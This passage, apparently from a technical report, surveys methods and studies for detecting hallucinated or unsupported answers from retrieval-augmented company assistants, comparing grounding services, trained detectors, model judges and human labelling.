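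Es and colleagues tested the score on their 50 questions about recent events. ChatGPT answered each question once with the Wikipedia page and once without it, and people chose the more faithful answer. The Ragas score was higher for the same answer in 95 percent of pairs, compared with 72 percent agreement when ChatGPT rated each answer from 0 to 10 and 54 percent when it picked one directly. This test was fairly easy because the answers written without the page probably contained several errors, while a company's check may have to find one wrong number in an otherwise faithful answer.

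Like a truthfulness rating, the share of supported claims can hide such an error, since an answer with nine supported claims and one false hotel limit scores 0.9. *RAGBench* (Friel, Belyi and Sanyal, 2024), a collection of 100,000 RAG examples, therefore counts an answer as grounded only if the source supports every part of it. Under that rule, false alarms become more likely as the number of claims grows. If a judge wrongly rejects 5 percent of supported claims, independently of one another, it will flag 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, of faultless answers with ten claims.

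### Judges, entailment models and trained detectors

Giving a general-purpose judge the source is the most flexible way to test a claim. The judge can follow a paraphrase or add up figures from a table, and a team can change its instructions by editing the prompt.

An entailment model is smaller and estimates only whether a claim follows from the source. Cherif (2026) points out in *HalluScan* that its result depends on how well earlier steps split the answer into claims and found the evidence. Many such models distinguish claims the source contradicts, like B's 220 euros, from claims it neither supports nor contradicts, like C's extra fact. Microsoft wrote in a 2024 blog post that it had trained such a model for its own service because simply asking a language model caught too few unsupported claims.

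The Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), from the search company Vectara, returns the probability that a whole response is consistent with its source. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* gives an example in which the source is "I am in the United States" and the response is "I am in California". The score is 0.3, because someone in the United States need not be in California. MiniCheck, another small model, takes a document and a single sentence, so a program has to split the answer into sentences first.

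Lynx is a larger detector that Patronus AI made by further training Meta's Llama 3 on labelled answers. It writes out its reasoning and returns "PASS" or "FAIL". Under its prompt, an answer must not contradict the document or add new information, so C would fail.

### Matching numbers and names

For amounts, dates and names, a program can check an answer without any model. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the software company FlowX.AI that extracts values from documents such as insurance claims. Its checking program looks for each value in the source, first as an exact match, then as a near match that allows for differences in format, and then beside an expected label such as "Total:". Further rules test whether the values are consistent, for example whether the lines of an invoice add up to its total.

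If 220 appears nowhere in the travel policy, this program would flag B, however plausible the sentence sounded. But a number can match the source and still be used in a wrong claim. In an example from Amazon's documentation, a bank charges 23.99 percent for late credit card payments, and an assistant gives 23.99 percent as the card's transaction charge. Looking for a label near the number helps with such cases. The program could also flag a correct answer if it contains a calculated value. A correct total of 540 euros for three nights would have no match unless the program also did the multiplication.

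Răduță and colleagues recommend several independent checks, because an error then has to get past all of them. If two checks each miss 10 percent of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 1 percent of errors get past both. The figures in the paper's case study are illustrative, so they are not evidence that real checks fail independently. Two checks that use the same outdated policy will both pass E. Adding checks also increases false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 10 percent of good answers, again independently, and the team acts on either flag, it will wrongly flag 19 percent of them.

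### Services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google

A company can also buy a grounding check. The table summarises AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* and Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*. Microsoft's length limits come from the 2024 version of its page and may have changed.

| | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
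| Input | Source, question, answer | Sources, answer, type of task; the question for question answering | Source passages, answer |
| Output | Grounding score and relevance score, each 0 to 1 | Grounded or not; optional explanation and correction | Support score from 0 to 1, citations; optional score for each claim |
| Source limit | 100,000 characters | 55,000 characters | 200 passages of up to 10,000 characters |
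| Answer limit | 5,000 characters | 7,500 characters | 4,096 words and full stops |

Amazon's two scores separate the failures in B and D. In its example, the source gives the capitals of Britain and Japan, and the user asks for Japan's. "The capital of Japan is London" gets a low grounding score, and "The capital of UK is London" gets a low relevance score. The service can block any answer that scores below either threshold, and Amazon calls all such answers hallucinations in its documentation. D would count as a hallucination even though it follows the policy, but a reviewer could see from the separate scores what was wrong.

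The relevance score is lenient towards long answers because the service processes a response in chunks and treats the whole response as relevant if any one chunk is. When an assistant sends its answer piece by piece, the employee may read an irrelevant answer before the service marks it.

Google's service doesn't receive the question, so it can't detect that D is off topic. It treats each sentence as one claim and rejects the whole sentence if any part lacks support. In the documentation's example, the source names Kate Winslet and Leonardo DiCaprio as the stars of *Titanic*. The sentence "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" gets no citation, and the two-sentence answer that contains it scores 0.54. C would therefore score about 0.5 if its extra fact were in a separate sentence, but could score close to 0 if both facts were in one sentence.

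Google puts the response time at under half a second, so an assistant can wait for the result before it replies. Microsoft offers a fast mode for live use and a slower one that gives reasons for its results. In Microsoft's *Quickstart* from 2024, the service also returned the unsupported words, such as a wrong hourly wage, and the percentage of the text that was ungrounded. Microsoft has optimised the service for English, which matters to a company whose staff write in other languages.

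None of the three documentation pages gives a recall or false alarm rate. A company has to measure both on its own answers.

### True additions and small talk

C is difficult because an addition the source doesn't support may still be useful. *HalluciNot* (Paudel, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2025) sorts the statements of company assistants into four types. The examples here are invented.

| Type | Example | Suitable check |
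|---|---|---|
| Context | "The limit is 180 euros a night." | Compare with the source document |
| Common knowledge | "Munich hotels cost more during Oktoberfest." | Accept if generally known to be true |
| Enterprise knowledge | "The finance team approves exceptions." | Compare with other company knowledge |
| Innocuous | "Have a good trip!" | None |

The researchers work for AIMon Labs, which makes the detector HDM-2. HDM-2 first compares the response with the source and gives every word a score. Sentences that look unsupported go to a second classifier, which uses a small language model's internal states to estimate whether the sentences conflict with common knowledge. On the company's own dataset, this second step had a balanced accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for GPT-4o.

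The second step checks truthfulness without the source, so it has the usual weakness on private facts. The first step might correctly flag B's 220 euros, and the second might then clear the figure because it is plausible. Paudel and colleagues propose training the detector further on company documents to handle enterprise knowledge, but their experiments cover only context and common knowledge. A simpler safeguard would be never to clear a claim about the company's own amounts, deadlines or procedures on the basis of common knowledge.

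Small talk also causes false alarms, because no policy supports a sentence like "Here is what I found." Google's service marks such sentences as not requiring a check. Amazon's Classic setting lowers the grounding score for anything the source doesn't state, including friendly phrases and reasonable inferences, while its Standard setting allows for both. Classic is the default, so a team with a chatty assistant could get many false alarms without knowing why. Amazon advises customers who switch settings to test their thresholds again, because the same answer can receive different scores.

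### Errors that people marked

RAGTruth, the collection of human-marked answers that Kumar and colleagues used in their experiments, has become a standard test of grounding checks since its publication in 2024. It contains the output of six language models from 2023, which answered questions, summarised texts and wrote descriptions from data. The models made their errors without being told to.

HDM-2 scored an F1 of 0.85 on RAGTruth. Paudel and colleagues compared this with figures from the original RAGTruth study, which reported 0.79 for a specially trained Llama 2 model and 0.63 for GPT-4 Turbo with a prompt. Because HDM-2 was trained partly on RAGTruth's own training examples and the other figures are older, the comparison doesn't show how well HDM-2 would do on a company's documents or against a current judge.

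Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, introduced a harder test called TRIVIA+ in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026). Its 3,224 samples have sources that average 9,300 characters and run to 94,000, compared with an average of 1,300 in the question-answering part of RAGTruth. To find more errors for the same annotation effort, the researchers chose questions on which a large commercial model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. They also collected answers from two other models. About 35 percent of the answers were unfaithful.

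The annotators labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary, and supplementary sentences counted as faithful. One trained annotator alone was right about 77 percent of the time, and two who agreed were right 89 percent of the time, so each sample received up to six votes. Some of the remaining disagreement between detectors and labels may therefore come from wrong labels.

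The table gives F1 for three of the detectors. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on labelled examples. The plain judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a fixed prompt, and SelfCheckGPT used the same model to compare repeated answers.

| Detector | HaluEval, errors made to order | RAGTruth questions, natural errors | TRIVIA+, natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
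| Plain judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.675 |

The trained detector was almost perfect on HaluEval, where a model had been asked to write false answers, but far weaker on natural errors. A vendor's result on artificial errors is therefore a poor guide to how well its detector will perform in practice.

On RAGTruth, the trained detector has a higher F1 than the judge, but the judge has a slightly higher balanced accuracy. The published figures imply that the judge caught 86 percent of the bad answers and wrongly flagged about 20 percent of the good ones, while the trained detector caught 70 percent and wrongly flagged about 9 percent. These rates give balanced accuracies of 0.83 for the judge and 0.81 for the detector. SelfCheckGPT caught 92 percent of the bad answers but also flagged about 73 percent of the good ones. This high false-alarm rate supports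 the doubts about using repeated answers when the assistant has retrieved passages.

All the detectors did worse when the source was long. With sources under 1,000 characters, the judge had an F1 of 0.71 on TRIVIA+ and the trained detector 0.73. With sources over 5,000 characters, or about two pages, the scores fell to 0.62 and 0.50. F1 also depends on how common errors are, so a different share of bad answers in the long group could explain part of the drop. Still, a company would do well to give its checker the relevant page of the travel policy rather than the whole manual. Google Cloud also recommends breaking a large source into smaller passages.

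### When a model supplies the labels

Chen and colleagues also tested replacing the human labels with a language model's verdicts. A judge whose prompt included three worked examples had an F1 of 0.69 against the human labels and 0.93 against the model's verdicts. The judge and the model made many of the same mistakes, which counted as correct when the model's verdicts were the reference. A company that validates one judge with another could easily get a similarly inflated score.

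This also affects an older finding in favour of small models. Friel and colleagues, who work for the vendor Galileo, trained a 400-million-parameter entailment model on RAGBench, whose sources include product manuals, technical support notes and contracts. The model outperformed general-purpose judges on many parts of the collection. But GPT-4 had labelled both the training and the test examples, so the small model may have done well partly because it learned to label answers as GPT-4 does. The labels were fairly good where the researchers could check them. GPT-4 agreed with people on 93 percent of the answers to questions about a Jeep owner's manual.

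Chen and colleagues suggest that the plain judge now does so well against trained detectors because language models have improved and the prompt is carefully written.

### Five detectors on six datasets

*Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* compared HHEM, Lynx, a plain judge, Prometheus 2 and the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM). The plain judge and TLM both used GPT-4o mini. The paper calls all five reference-free because none is given a correct answer, but each is given the question, the retrieved passages and the answer being checked. The results therefore don't show how well a judge works without the source.

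| Dataset | Material | Best detectors by AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| FinQA | Financial reports, often with calculations | TLM and plain judge |
| ELI5 | Simplified explanations | Prometheus and TLM, neither very accurate |
| FinanceBench | Company filings | TLM and plain judge |
| PubMedQA | Medical abstracts | Prometheus and TLM |
| CovidQA | Research on COVID-19 | TLM, then Prometheus and plain judge |
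| DROP | Wikipedia passages that require counting or arithmetic | TLM, then plain judge |

TLM was in the top two on every dataset. Cleanlab, which sells TLM, hosts the study's code, so this result needs independent confirmation, as does TLM's win in the earlier comparison by Goh and colleagues. The plain judge's good results are more useful to a company, because the company can set up such a judge with any model.

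HHEM is not among the leaders on any dataset. This may be partly because the study labels every incorrect answer a hallucination, while HHEM estimates only whether an answer is consistent with its source. DROP contains questions such as which team scored the fewest points in the first half of a game. The source may list the scores without stating the totals, so a checker has to add them up to check the answer. Lynx was tested on only two datasets because Patronus AI had used the other four to train it.

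### The same accuracy, different errors

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) report newer results on RAGTruth in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*. Decision models return a verdict from a fixed list, with a probability, and write no explanation, which makes them fast and cheap. The researchers tested five of them and OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Sol on 2,675 responses, giving every judge the source document.

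Two decision models, Perplexity Decider and Jev, tied with GPT-6 Sol at a balanced accuracy of about 0.83. The other three ranged from 0.64 to 0.76, so a low price doesn't guarantee a usable check. The three tied models made very different errors. The last three rows show what their error rates would mean for an assistant that gives 10,000 answers, 400 of them bad.

| | Perplexity Decider | Jev | GPT-6 Sol |
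|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| False alarm rate | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Cost of the 2,675 checks | $0.09 | $0.22 | $10.97 |
| Errors caught | 274 | 318 | 376 |
| False alarms | 307 | 1,382 | 2,765 |
| Precision | 47% | 19% | 12% |

Reviewers would read about two flagged answers for each real error with Perplexity Decider and about eight with GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6 Sol would miss 24 errors instead of 126. A company with few reviewers might prefer Perplexity Decider, while one whose assistant advises on medication might accept the extra work. All three judges also give probabilities, so a team could move the cut-off to catch more errors or reduce the review work.

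These error rates may not carry over exactly to a current assistant, which may make subtler mistakes than the 2023 models that wrote RAGTruth's answers. The comparison still shows why a single accuracy figure is a poor basis for choosing a checker.

Liu and colleagues also sent the strongest decision model's least confident verdicts to the next model. This raised balanced accuracy by 1.9 to 3.3 points on three of the five types of hallucination they studied. They warn that the gain is an optimistic estimate, because they used the test examples themselves to choose how many verdicts to pass on.

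### Outdated and missing passages

A grounding check treats its source as correct, so it passes E, and an automatic correction can introduce an error. In one of Microsoft's examples, a customer asks for the current interest rate, the assistant answers 5 percent, and the source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The service flags the answer and rewrites it as 4.5 percent, without the date. If the rate has since risen to 5 percent, the correction has replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Similarly, a check against last year's travel policy could change A's correct 180 euros to 160.

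Microsoft advises customers to keep their sources accurate and up to date. Supplying both policies would not necessarily solve the problem, because Google's service counts a claim as grounded if at least one passage supports it. By that definition, an answer of 160 euros would pass even with the current policy in the list. A team could instead remove replaced policies from the index, or have a program compare the date of each retrieved page with the date of the latest version.

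A missed passage can cause either kind of error. If the search doesn't find the travel policy and the assistant correctly guesses 180 euros, the check will flag the answer. The flag is still useful, since the next guess may be wrong. If the search returns the limit for another city and the assistant copies it, the wrong limit passes because it matches the source. Răduță and colleagues point out that a judge and an assistant given the same wrong passage may agree on a false answer.

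Answer F is also hard to score. The assistant replies that the documents do not settle the question, so it makes no claim about hotels. A program might find nothing to score, or it might treat the reply as a claim about the documents and look for a passage that supports it. If the original search missed the policy, the judge can confirm only that the retrieved passages don't contain the limit. Checking whether the company has one requires a new search.

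### Searching for evidence afterwards

A new search is also the fallback when nobody recorded which passages the assistant used. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, used one to check long answers about law, medicine and research. They had told the models to cite their sources, and their judge checked each claim in four steps:

1. A model extracts individual claims from the answer, each with the source it cites.
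2. A second model writes search queries and decides after each round whether it has enough evidence. It can search up to five times and open web pages and PDF files.
3. A program selects the most relevant blocks of text, up to about 1,500 words.
4. A judge decides whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. If it can't decide, a model with its own web search takes over.

SAFE, an older method, reads only the short extracts that a search engine displays, which may omit the sentence that settles a claim, especially if it is in a table or a footnote. One claim in the study described SimpleQA, a set of test questions, as covering time-sensitive knowledge. The cited paper exists, but it requires answers that do not change over time. A reader who checked only the title would have missed the error.

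Two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims from ten answers, which took about ten hours. The new judge agreed with them on whether the source supported a claim 87.9 percent of the time, compared with 84.9 percent for an OpenAI model with web search and 81.8 percent for SAFE. The students agreed with each other 92.5 percent of the time. The new judge's three-point lead over the OpenAI model amounts to about four claims and could be chance, but the judge cost about a third as much.

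The results show why checking an answer requires reading the source, not just confirming that it exists. When Claude Opus 4.5 answered research questions with web search, 7 percent of its claims had a faulty reference, but for 29.5 percent the cited source did not support the content. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the figures were 6.4 and 51.6 percent. Newer models may do better, but the assistant in the Bloomberg pilot made the same kind of error.

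A company would search its own files instead of the web. The check would then compare each answer with the documents that exist now, which may differ from those the assistant saw. This helps if the index now holds only the current policy, because the check would flag E, which an ordinary grounding check passes. But it would also flag an answer of 160 euros from last year that was right at the time, so the reviewer needs to know the date of each answer.

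The wording of the search can also affect the result of the check. If the old policy is still in the index, a query for "hotel limit 160 euros" is likely to return it and appear to confirm E. Searching with the employee's original question avoids steering the results towards the answer being tested. If the search finds nothing, the team should record the claim as unchecked, because the right document may be missing from the index.

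## Studies of company and service assistants

Most of the benchmarks described so far use public questions. An assistant for staff or customers also has to cope with untidy documents and reply quickly, so any check on its answers must be fast. Many service messages are greetings or questions, which no document can confirm or contradict. Zimmerman, Tredup and colleagues (2024) worked on these problems in *Two-tiered Encoder-based Hallucination Detection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Wild*, using customer-service conversations from four large brands. They trained small models that did better than existing detectors, and found it valuable to add a small amount of the companies' own data to public training data.

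### A company assistant at Bloomberg

To prevent the faulty citations seen in the Bloomberg pilot, Kabra and colleagues built EvidenT, which checks the evidence before it writes the answer. First, a model copies relevant passages word for word from the retrieved documents. A program then breaks each passage into overlapping runs of five words and counts how many appear in the cited document. The program keeps the whole passage if more than 70 percent match, and only the matching part if fewer do. If none match, it looks for the passage in the other retrieved documents and either corrects the citation or drops the passage. A second model call writes the answer from the remaining text.

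The researchers tested EvidenT on about 500 questions from the pilot and compared it with a prompt that only told the same model to cite its sources.

| | Llama 8B, prompt only | Llama 8B, EvidenT | Llama 70B, prompt only | Llama 70B, EvidenT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers citing a page the search did not return | 31% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Answers citing a document that experts had chosen | 52% | 77% | 73% | 93% |

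The zeros follow from the design, because the program discards any passage it can't find in a retrieved document. The second row is more informative, but an answer counts there if it cites at least one document that the experts considered sufficient. Neither row shows whether the answers report the documents correctly.

Matching words can also miss a small change. A 30-word passage contains 26 runs of five words. If the model changed the hotel limit in the middle from 180 to 220 euros, five runs would no longer match, but the other 21 (81 percent) would, so the program would keep the passage. Such errors should be rare when a model is copying, but adding a separate check on numbers would be sensible.

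EvidenT uses no judge for this check. Kabra and colleagues did try one for a different task, rating whether the extracted passages were relevant to the employee's question, but its ratings correlated only weakly with people's (0.3). They attribute the weak correlation to the specialised subject matter. A judge that doesn't know a company's products can get relevance wrong too, even though it may look like the easier score.

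After launch, more than 200 employees used the system over five months. Their thumbs-up ratings were 28 percent better in relative terms than for the older assistant, and their relevance ratings improved by 19 percent. Kabra and colleagues caution that the search, the interface and the mix of users may also have affected these figures. The ratings don't measure truth, since an employee given a false hotel limit in fluent prose has no reason to click thumbs-down.

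### A simulated workplace with six scores

Companies rarely release their email for research, so Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) generated synthetic emails in *WINSYN*. Their software expands a short project description into employees, tasks and daily diaries. A model writes questions and reference answers from the diaries, and then writes emails that agree with those answers. The four projects contain 601 emails and 100 questions.

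Two assistants, called ReAct and Onyx, searched the emails and answered the questions. GPT-5.4 powered both of them and also served as the judge. Each score had its own inputs:

| Score | What the judge saw | Range of averages |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Question, answer, reference answer | 0.41–0.67 |
| Soundness (no conflict with the reference) | Question, answer, reference answer | 0.75–0.88 |
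| Relevance | Question, answer, reference answer | 0.59–0.75 |
| Faithfulness | Question, answer, retrieved passages | 0.88–0.93 |
| Readability | Question, answer | 0.81–0.95 |
| Retrieval accuracy | Question, retrieved passages, correct documents | 0.38–0.55 |

Faithfulness was high throughout, but completeness was often below one half. An answer can follow the retrieved passages closely and still leave out much of what the employee needed, because the search didn't find it.

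Onyx had the higher relevance score on all four projects, so a team that looked only at relevance would have picked it. ReAct had the higher combined score on all four. In the combined score, completeness and soundness each count for 30 percent, relevance and faithfulness for 15 percent each, and readability for 10 percent. An answer with no support in the retrieved emails could therefore still score 0.85 if it did perfectly on everything else.

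Some of the email threads contain a mistake that a later message corrects. If the search returned only the first message, the faithfulness judge would pass the mistake, as it would pass answer E. The soundness judge might catch it, because it has the reference answer.

*WINSYN* is a good example of how to document a judge's inputs, but it offers little evidence that the judge's scores were correct. Models wrote the reference answers, and programs and other models checked them. Every question also has an answer in the emails, so the scores don't show how the assistants behave when they should decline to answer.

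### A university policy assistant

*Unjamming Deferrals* includes human ratings of JAMN Bot, an assistant that answers students' questions about postponing exams. Its knowledge base consists of ten passages loosely based on a real university's policy. The researchers wrote 43 test questions, and three people rated each answer from 0 to 2 for support and for correctness. GPT-5.4 also rated the answers on this scale, with access to the retrieved passages. The researchers also wrote reference answers but don't state whether GPT-5.4 received them.

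The study compared the judge with people twice, once on the compressed model that JAMN Bot uses and once on a full-precision version of it. A filter blocked four malicious questions before any search, so those questions have no support rating.

| Version | Rating | Judge gave the same rating as people | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed | Support | 28 of 39 | 0.400 |
| Compressed | Correctness | 18 of 43 | 0.144 |
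| Full precision | Support | 29 of 39 | 0.389 |
| Full precision | Correctness | 30 of 43 | 0.463 |

On the version that students would use, the judge agreed moderately with people about support but hardly at all about correctness, even though it had the source. This may be partly because correctness was harder to define. The three people were unanimous on 35 of 39 support ratings but only 24 of 43 correctness ratings. However, pairs of people still had an average kappa of 0.60 on correctness, so the difficulty of defining it can't fully explain the judge's low agreement with them.

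The judge's scores also understated the difference between the two versions. People's average rating for correctness rose from 1.24 for the compressed model to 1.43 for the full-precision one, while the judge's rose only from 1.44 to about 1.48. A university that relied on the judge would have concluded that the cheaper version was almost as good. The two versions also ran on different services, so compression may not be the only cause of the gap. Fiedler's exam experiment showed the same risk, because the judge's error rates varied depending on which model's answers it was grading.

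A panel of model judges would not have revealed the problem, because GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5 397B agreed with one another on the full-precision answers about as well as the three people did. Judges can agree because they share a bias, so their judgments still need to be compared with people's.

### When the human labels are wrong

*Wnuan* (2026) describes an assistant trained on a company's own documents. Staff wrote 707 questions with reference answers, two judge models rated the assistant's responses as 0, 0.5 or 1 for correctness, and one subject expert labelled a sample. The judges gave higher ratings than the expert in 31 cases and lower ratings in 13. The same tendency appeared in the JAMN Bot study, but with only one expert here, we can't tell in how many of these cases another expert would have agreed with the judges.

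*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), a customer-support study, tested GPT-5.5 as a hallucination judge against human labels and found a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.74. The researchers examined the 291 disagreements and traced 177 of them to faulty labels or to differences in what counted as an error. In 70 cases, people had marked an error only because the labelling software had garbled the currency symbols. In another 40, the judge had correctly flagged a reply for lacking required information, an omission the human labellers had missed.

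The judge was therefore better than its first scores suggested. But an audit of disagreements can't find errors that both the judge and the people missed, so it tends to overstate the judge's accuracy. A team could correct for this by rechecking a few of the answers where the judge and the people agreed.

### Questions the documents cannot answer

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) addresses what an assistant should do when the company's files don't contain the answer. It reports an August 2026 test of three commercial RAG products. All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which makes one of the products.

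The researchers used 1,000 public trivia questions and gave each product the same 1,000 web documents, one collected for each question. For 18 questions, the document turned out not to contain the answer. The researchers kept these questions as a test, because an assistant that relies on its documents should decline to answer them. They asked every question three times, giving 54 trials of the unanswerable questions per product. Three judge models graded each response by majority vote, using the question and the reference answer but not the retrieved passages.

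| | OpenAI | Gemini | CustomGPT.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all questions | 94.8% | 96.8% | 86.6% |
| Declined to answer, all questions | 3.3% | 0.2% | 11.1% |
| Unanswerable questions answered, of 54 | 12 | 53 | 9 |
| Of those answers, factually correct | 6 | 33 | 6 |

Gemini had the best accuracy in the first row and almost never declined to answer. It answered 53 of the 54 unanswerable trials from its training, and 33 of those answers were true. A truthfulness score would pass the true ones, which may be harmless for trivia. With private documents, the same behavior would probably produce invented answers, as Do Rosario and colleagues also expect, although they did not test this.

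The researchers also looked at wrong answers to questions that the documents did cover. CustomGPT.ai gave only 64 and Gemini only 70, out of about 3,000 answers each. CustomGPT.ai cited a source in 98 percent of its wrong answers. Gemini attached retrieved passages to all of its wrong answers, but it did so for nearly every correct answer too, so their presence did not indicate whether an answer was correct. OpenAI's product does not report comparable data.

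The authors' employer has an interest in the results, but several details count in the study's favour. The researchers published their logs. They mistakenly told the other two products, but not CustomGPT.ai, to decline when the documents lacked the answer. CustomGPT.ai came last of the three on their main score. It answered the fewest unanswerable questions, but only one fewer than OpenAI out of 18, which could easily be chance. Gemini answered many more than either, a difference far too large to be chance.

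The choice of score matters more. A correct answer earned 1 point and a refusal 0, while a wrong answer, or any answer to an unanswerable question, lost 4 points. An assistant that is right with probability p can expect p − 4(1 − p) points from answering, so it should answer only if p is above 0.8. With this penalty, Gemini scores 0.793 and CustomGPT.ai 0.767. The order reverses with a penalty of 9, which requires 90 percent confidence: Gemini scores 0.588 and CustomGPT.ai 0.645. A company would have to choose the penalty based on its own costs. A wrong answer about a hotel limit may cost an employee 40 euros, while a wrong answer about a visa could cost far more than a refusal.

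### A mental-health chatbot

The lowest recall in these studies comes from work on mental-health chatbots rather than company question answering. For *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026) collected 4,418 messages to the chatbots, along with the replies. Clinicians, administrators, patients and caregivers labelled them. Three people from different groups had to agree on each label, and a senior expert settled disputes. The labellers found hallucinations, defined as confident but factually incorrect statements, in 87 replies, or 2 percent.

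The judges received the message and the reply, but no source document, and rated the severity of any hallucination from 1 to 10. Even with the cut-off that gave the best F1, GPT-4o mini missed 90.7 percent of the hallucinations. GPT-5 missed 84.6 percent and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, missed 92.4 percent. GPT-5 classified 93.6 percent of replies correctly, which is lower than the share it would have classified correctly by never flagging a reply.

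These judges had the same inputs as a company judge without the source, and errors may be about as rare in a good company assistant as in this study. But private company facts may be harder to judge. One of the study's examples of a hallucination is an invented drug, "Anxiolyze-500", which a judge could recognise as fake from public knowledge.

The labels, however, were less clear-cut than a hotel limit. Individual annotators averaged an F1 of only 0.54, even after the researchers had removed the weakest ones. Licensed professionals scored 0.43 and members of the general public 0.67, which raises some doubt about what the labels measure. A simple classifier that used only features such as length, punctuation and hedging words reached 0.66, not far below the 0.72 of the researchers' own system, so style may have predicted the labels nearly as well as content did. The 90.7 percent is therefore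 a reason to measure recall before trusting a low number of flags, but not an estimate of what a company's judge would miss.

### Sampling and labelling live answers

Reviewers can measure recall on live answers only if they can see the text the assistant received. JAMN Bot logs the retrieved passages with every response. The method in *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) for testing assistants that analyse company data also records each run step by step. With these records, a reviewer can tell whether the search missed the right passage or the assistant misread it. Do Rosario and colleagues found in early runs that the retrieved text contained the answer in a third of CustomGPT.ai's failures. If a company also stores the date or version of each document, reviewers can recognise answers like E.

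*K-FinHallu* (2026) describes how one company estimated its hallucination rate in a field test of a Korean financial service. Human assessors read 2,265 answers and marked 960 as having some kind of error. Experts then examined 434 of the 960 and confirmed hallucinations in 224, or 51.6 percent. Applying that share to all 960 gives about 495 answers with hallucinations, or 21.9 percent of the 2,265.

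This estimate assumes that the 434 answers were typical of the 960 and that the other 1,305 answers contained no hallucinations. It also depends on how hallucination is defined. The assessors treated outdated reference documents as a separate kind of error, so answer E would count among the 960 but perhaps not among the hallucinations.

If a judge does the first reading instead of people, the team also needs to label some of the answers that it passed. Labels on flagged answers alone give precision but not recall. Suppose a judge checks 10,000 answers in a month and flags 700. The numbers are invented:

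| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 700 | 9,300 |
| Random sample that people label | 200 | 300 |
| Bad answers in the sample | 120 | 3 |
| Estimated bad answers in total | 420 | 93 |

The estimated error rate is 513 in 10,000, or 5.1 percent, and the estimated recall is 420/513, or 0.82. Both estimates are uncertain because they depend on only three bad answers found in a sample of 300 passed answers. The true share of bad answers among those passed could plausibly be from 0.2 to 2.9 percent, which would put recall between about 0.96 and 0.61. This range would narrow with more labels on passed answers, but hardly at all with more on flagged ones.

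More verdicts from the judge would not help much either. *The RAT* (2026), a study of ways to combine human and automatic labels, added a judge's verdicts to 200 human-labelled answers, but they provided little extra information because the judge passed too many bad answers. The test used public questions, and a better judge might have helped more.

A prepared set of questions can supplement the live sample. In *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, the expert responsible for each business area writes the reference answers and a second analyst approves them. The reference answers can include claims that an answer must not make, such as last year's hotel limit. The researchers also tag questions by the risk of the decision involved, so that they can spot poor results on financial forecasts even when results on casual questions are good.

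A company can use the same labels to set its own thresholds, since another company's thresholds would reflect that company's documents and tolerance for errors. Kabra and colleagues tried several thresholds for EvidenT on their own data. Requiring 50 percent of the five-word runs to match kept 93 percent of passages and left 0.9 percent partly unsupported. Requiring 90 percent kept only 81 percent of passages and left 0.2 percent partly unsupported. They chose 70 percent, which kept 91 percent and left 0.6 percent partly unsupported.

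Refusals need their own count, because a refusal can be right or wrong:

| | Documents contain the answer | Documents do not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant answers | Check the answer against the source | Unsupported, even if true |
| Assistant declines | Failed search or too much caution | Correct |

The stored passages help separate the two causes in the lower left cell. CustomGPT.ai declined 289 times on questions that its documents covered. In 258 of those cases its search had returned no citations, which suggests the search was the cause. In the other 31, the search had returned citations but CustomGPT.ai still declined.

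*Orbit AI* (2026) tests workplace assistants with 100 questions, 20 of them unanswerable, and gives credit for admitting that the evidence is insufficient. It calculates faithfulness on all 100 questions for the assistants with documents, but only on the 20 unanswerable ones for the model without documents, and warns that the two figures are not comparable. A company comparing an old assistant with a new one would likewise need the same mix of answerable and unanswerable questions for both.

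Software that counts refusals also needs testing. Do Rosario and colleagues used a small model to sort responses into answers and refusals. The model failed without warning in a trial run, and the backup rule would have scored every refusal as a wrong answer.
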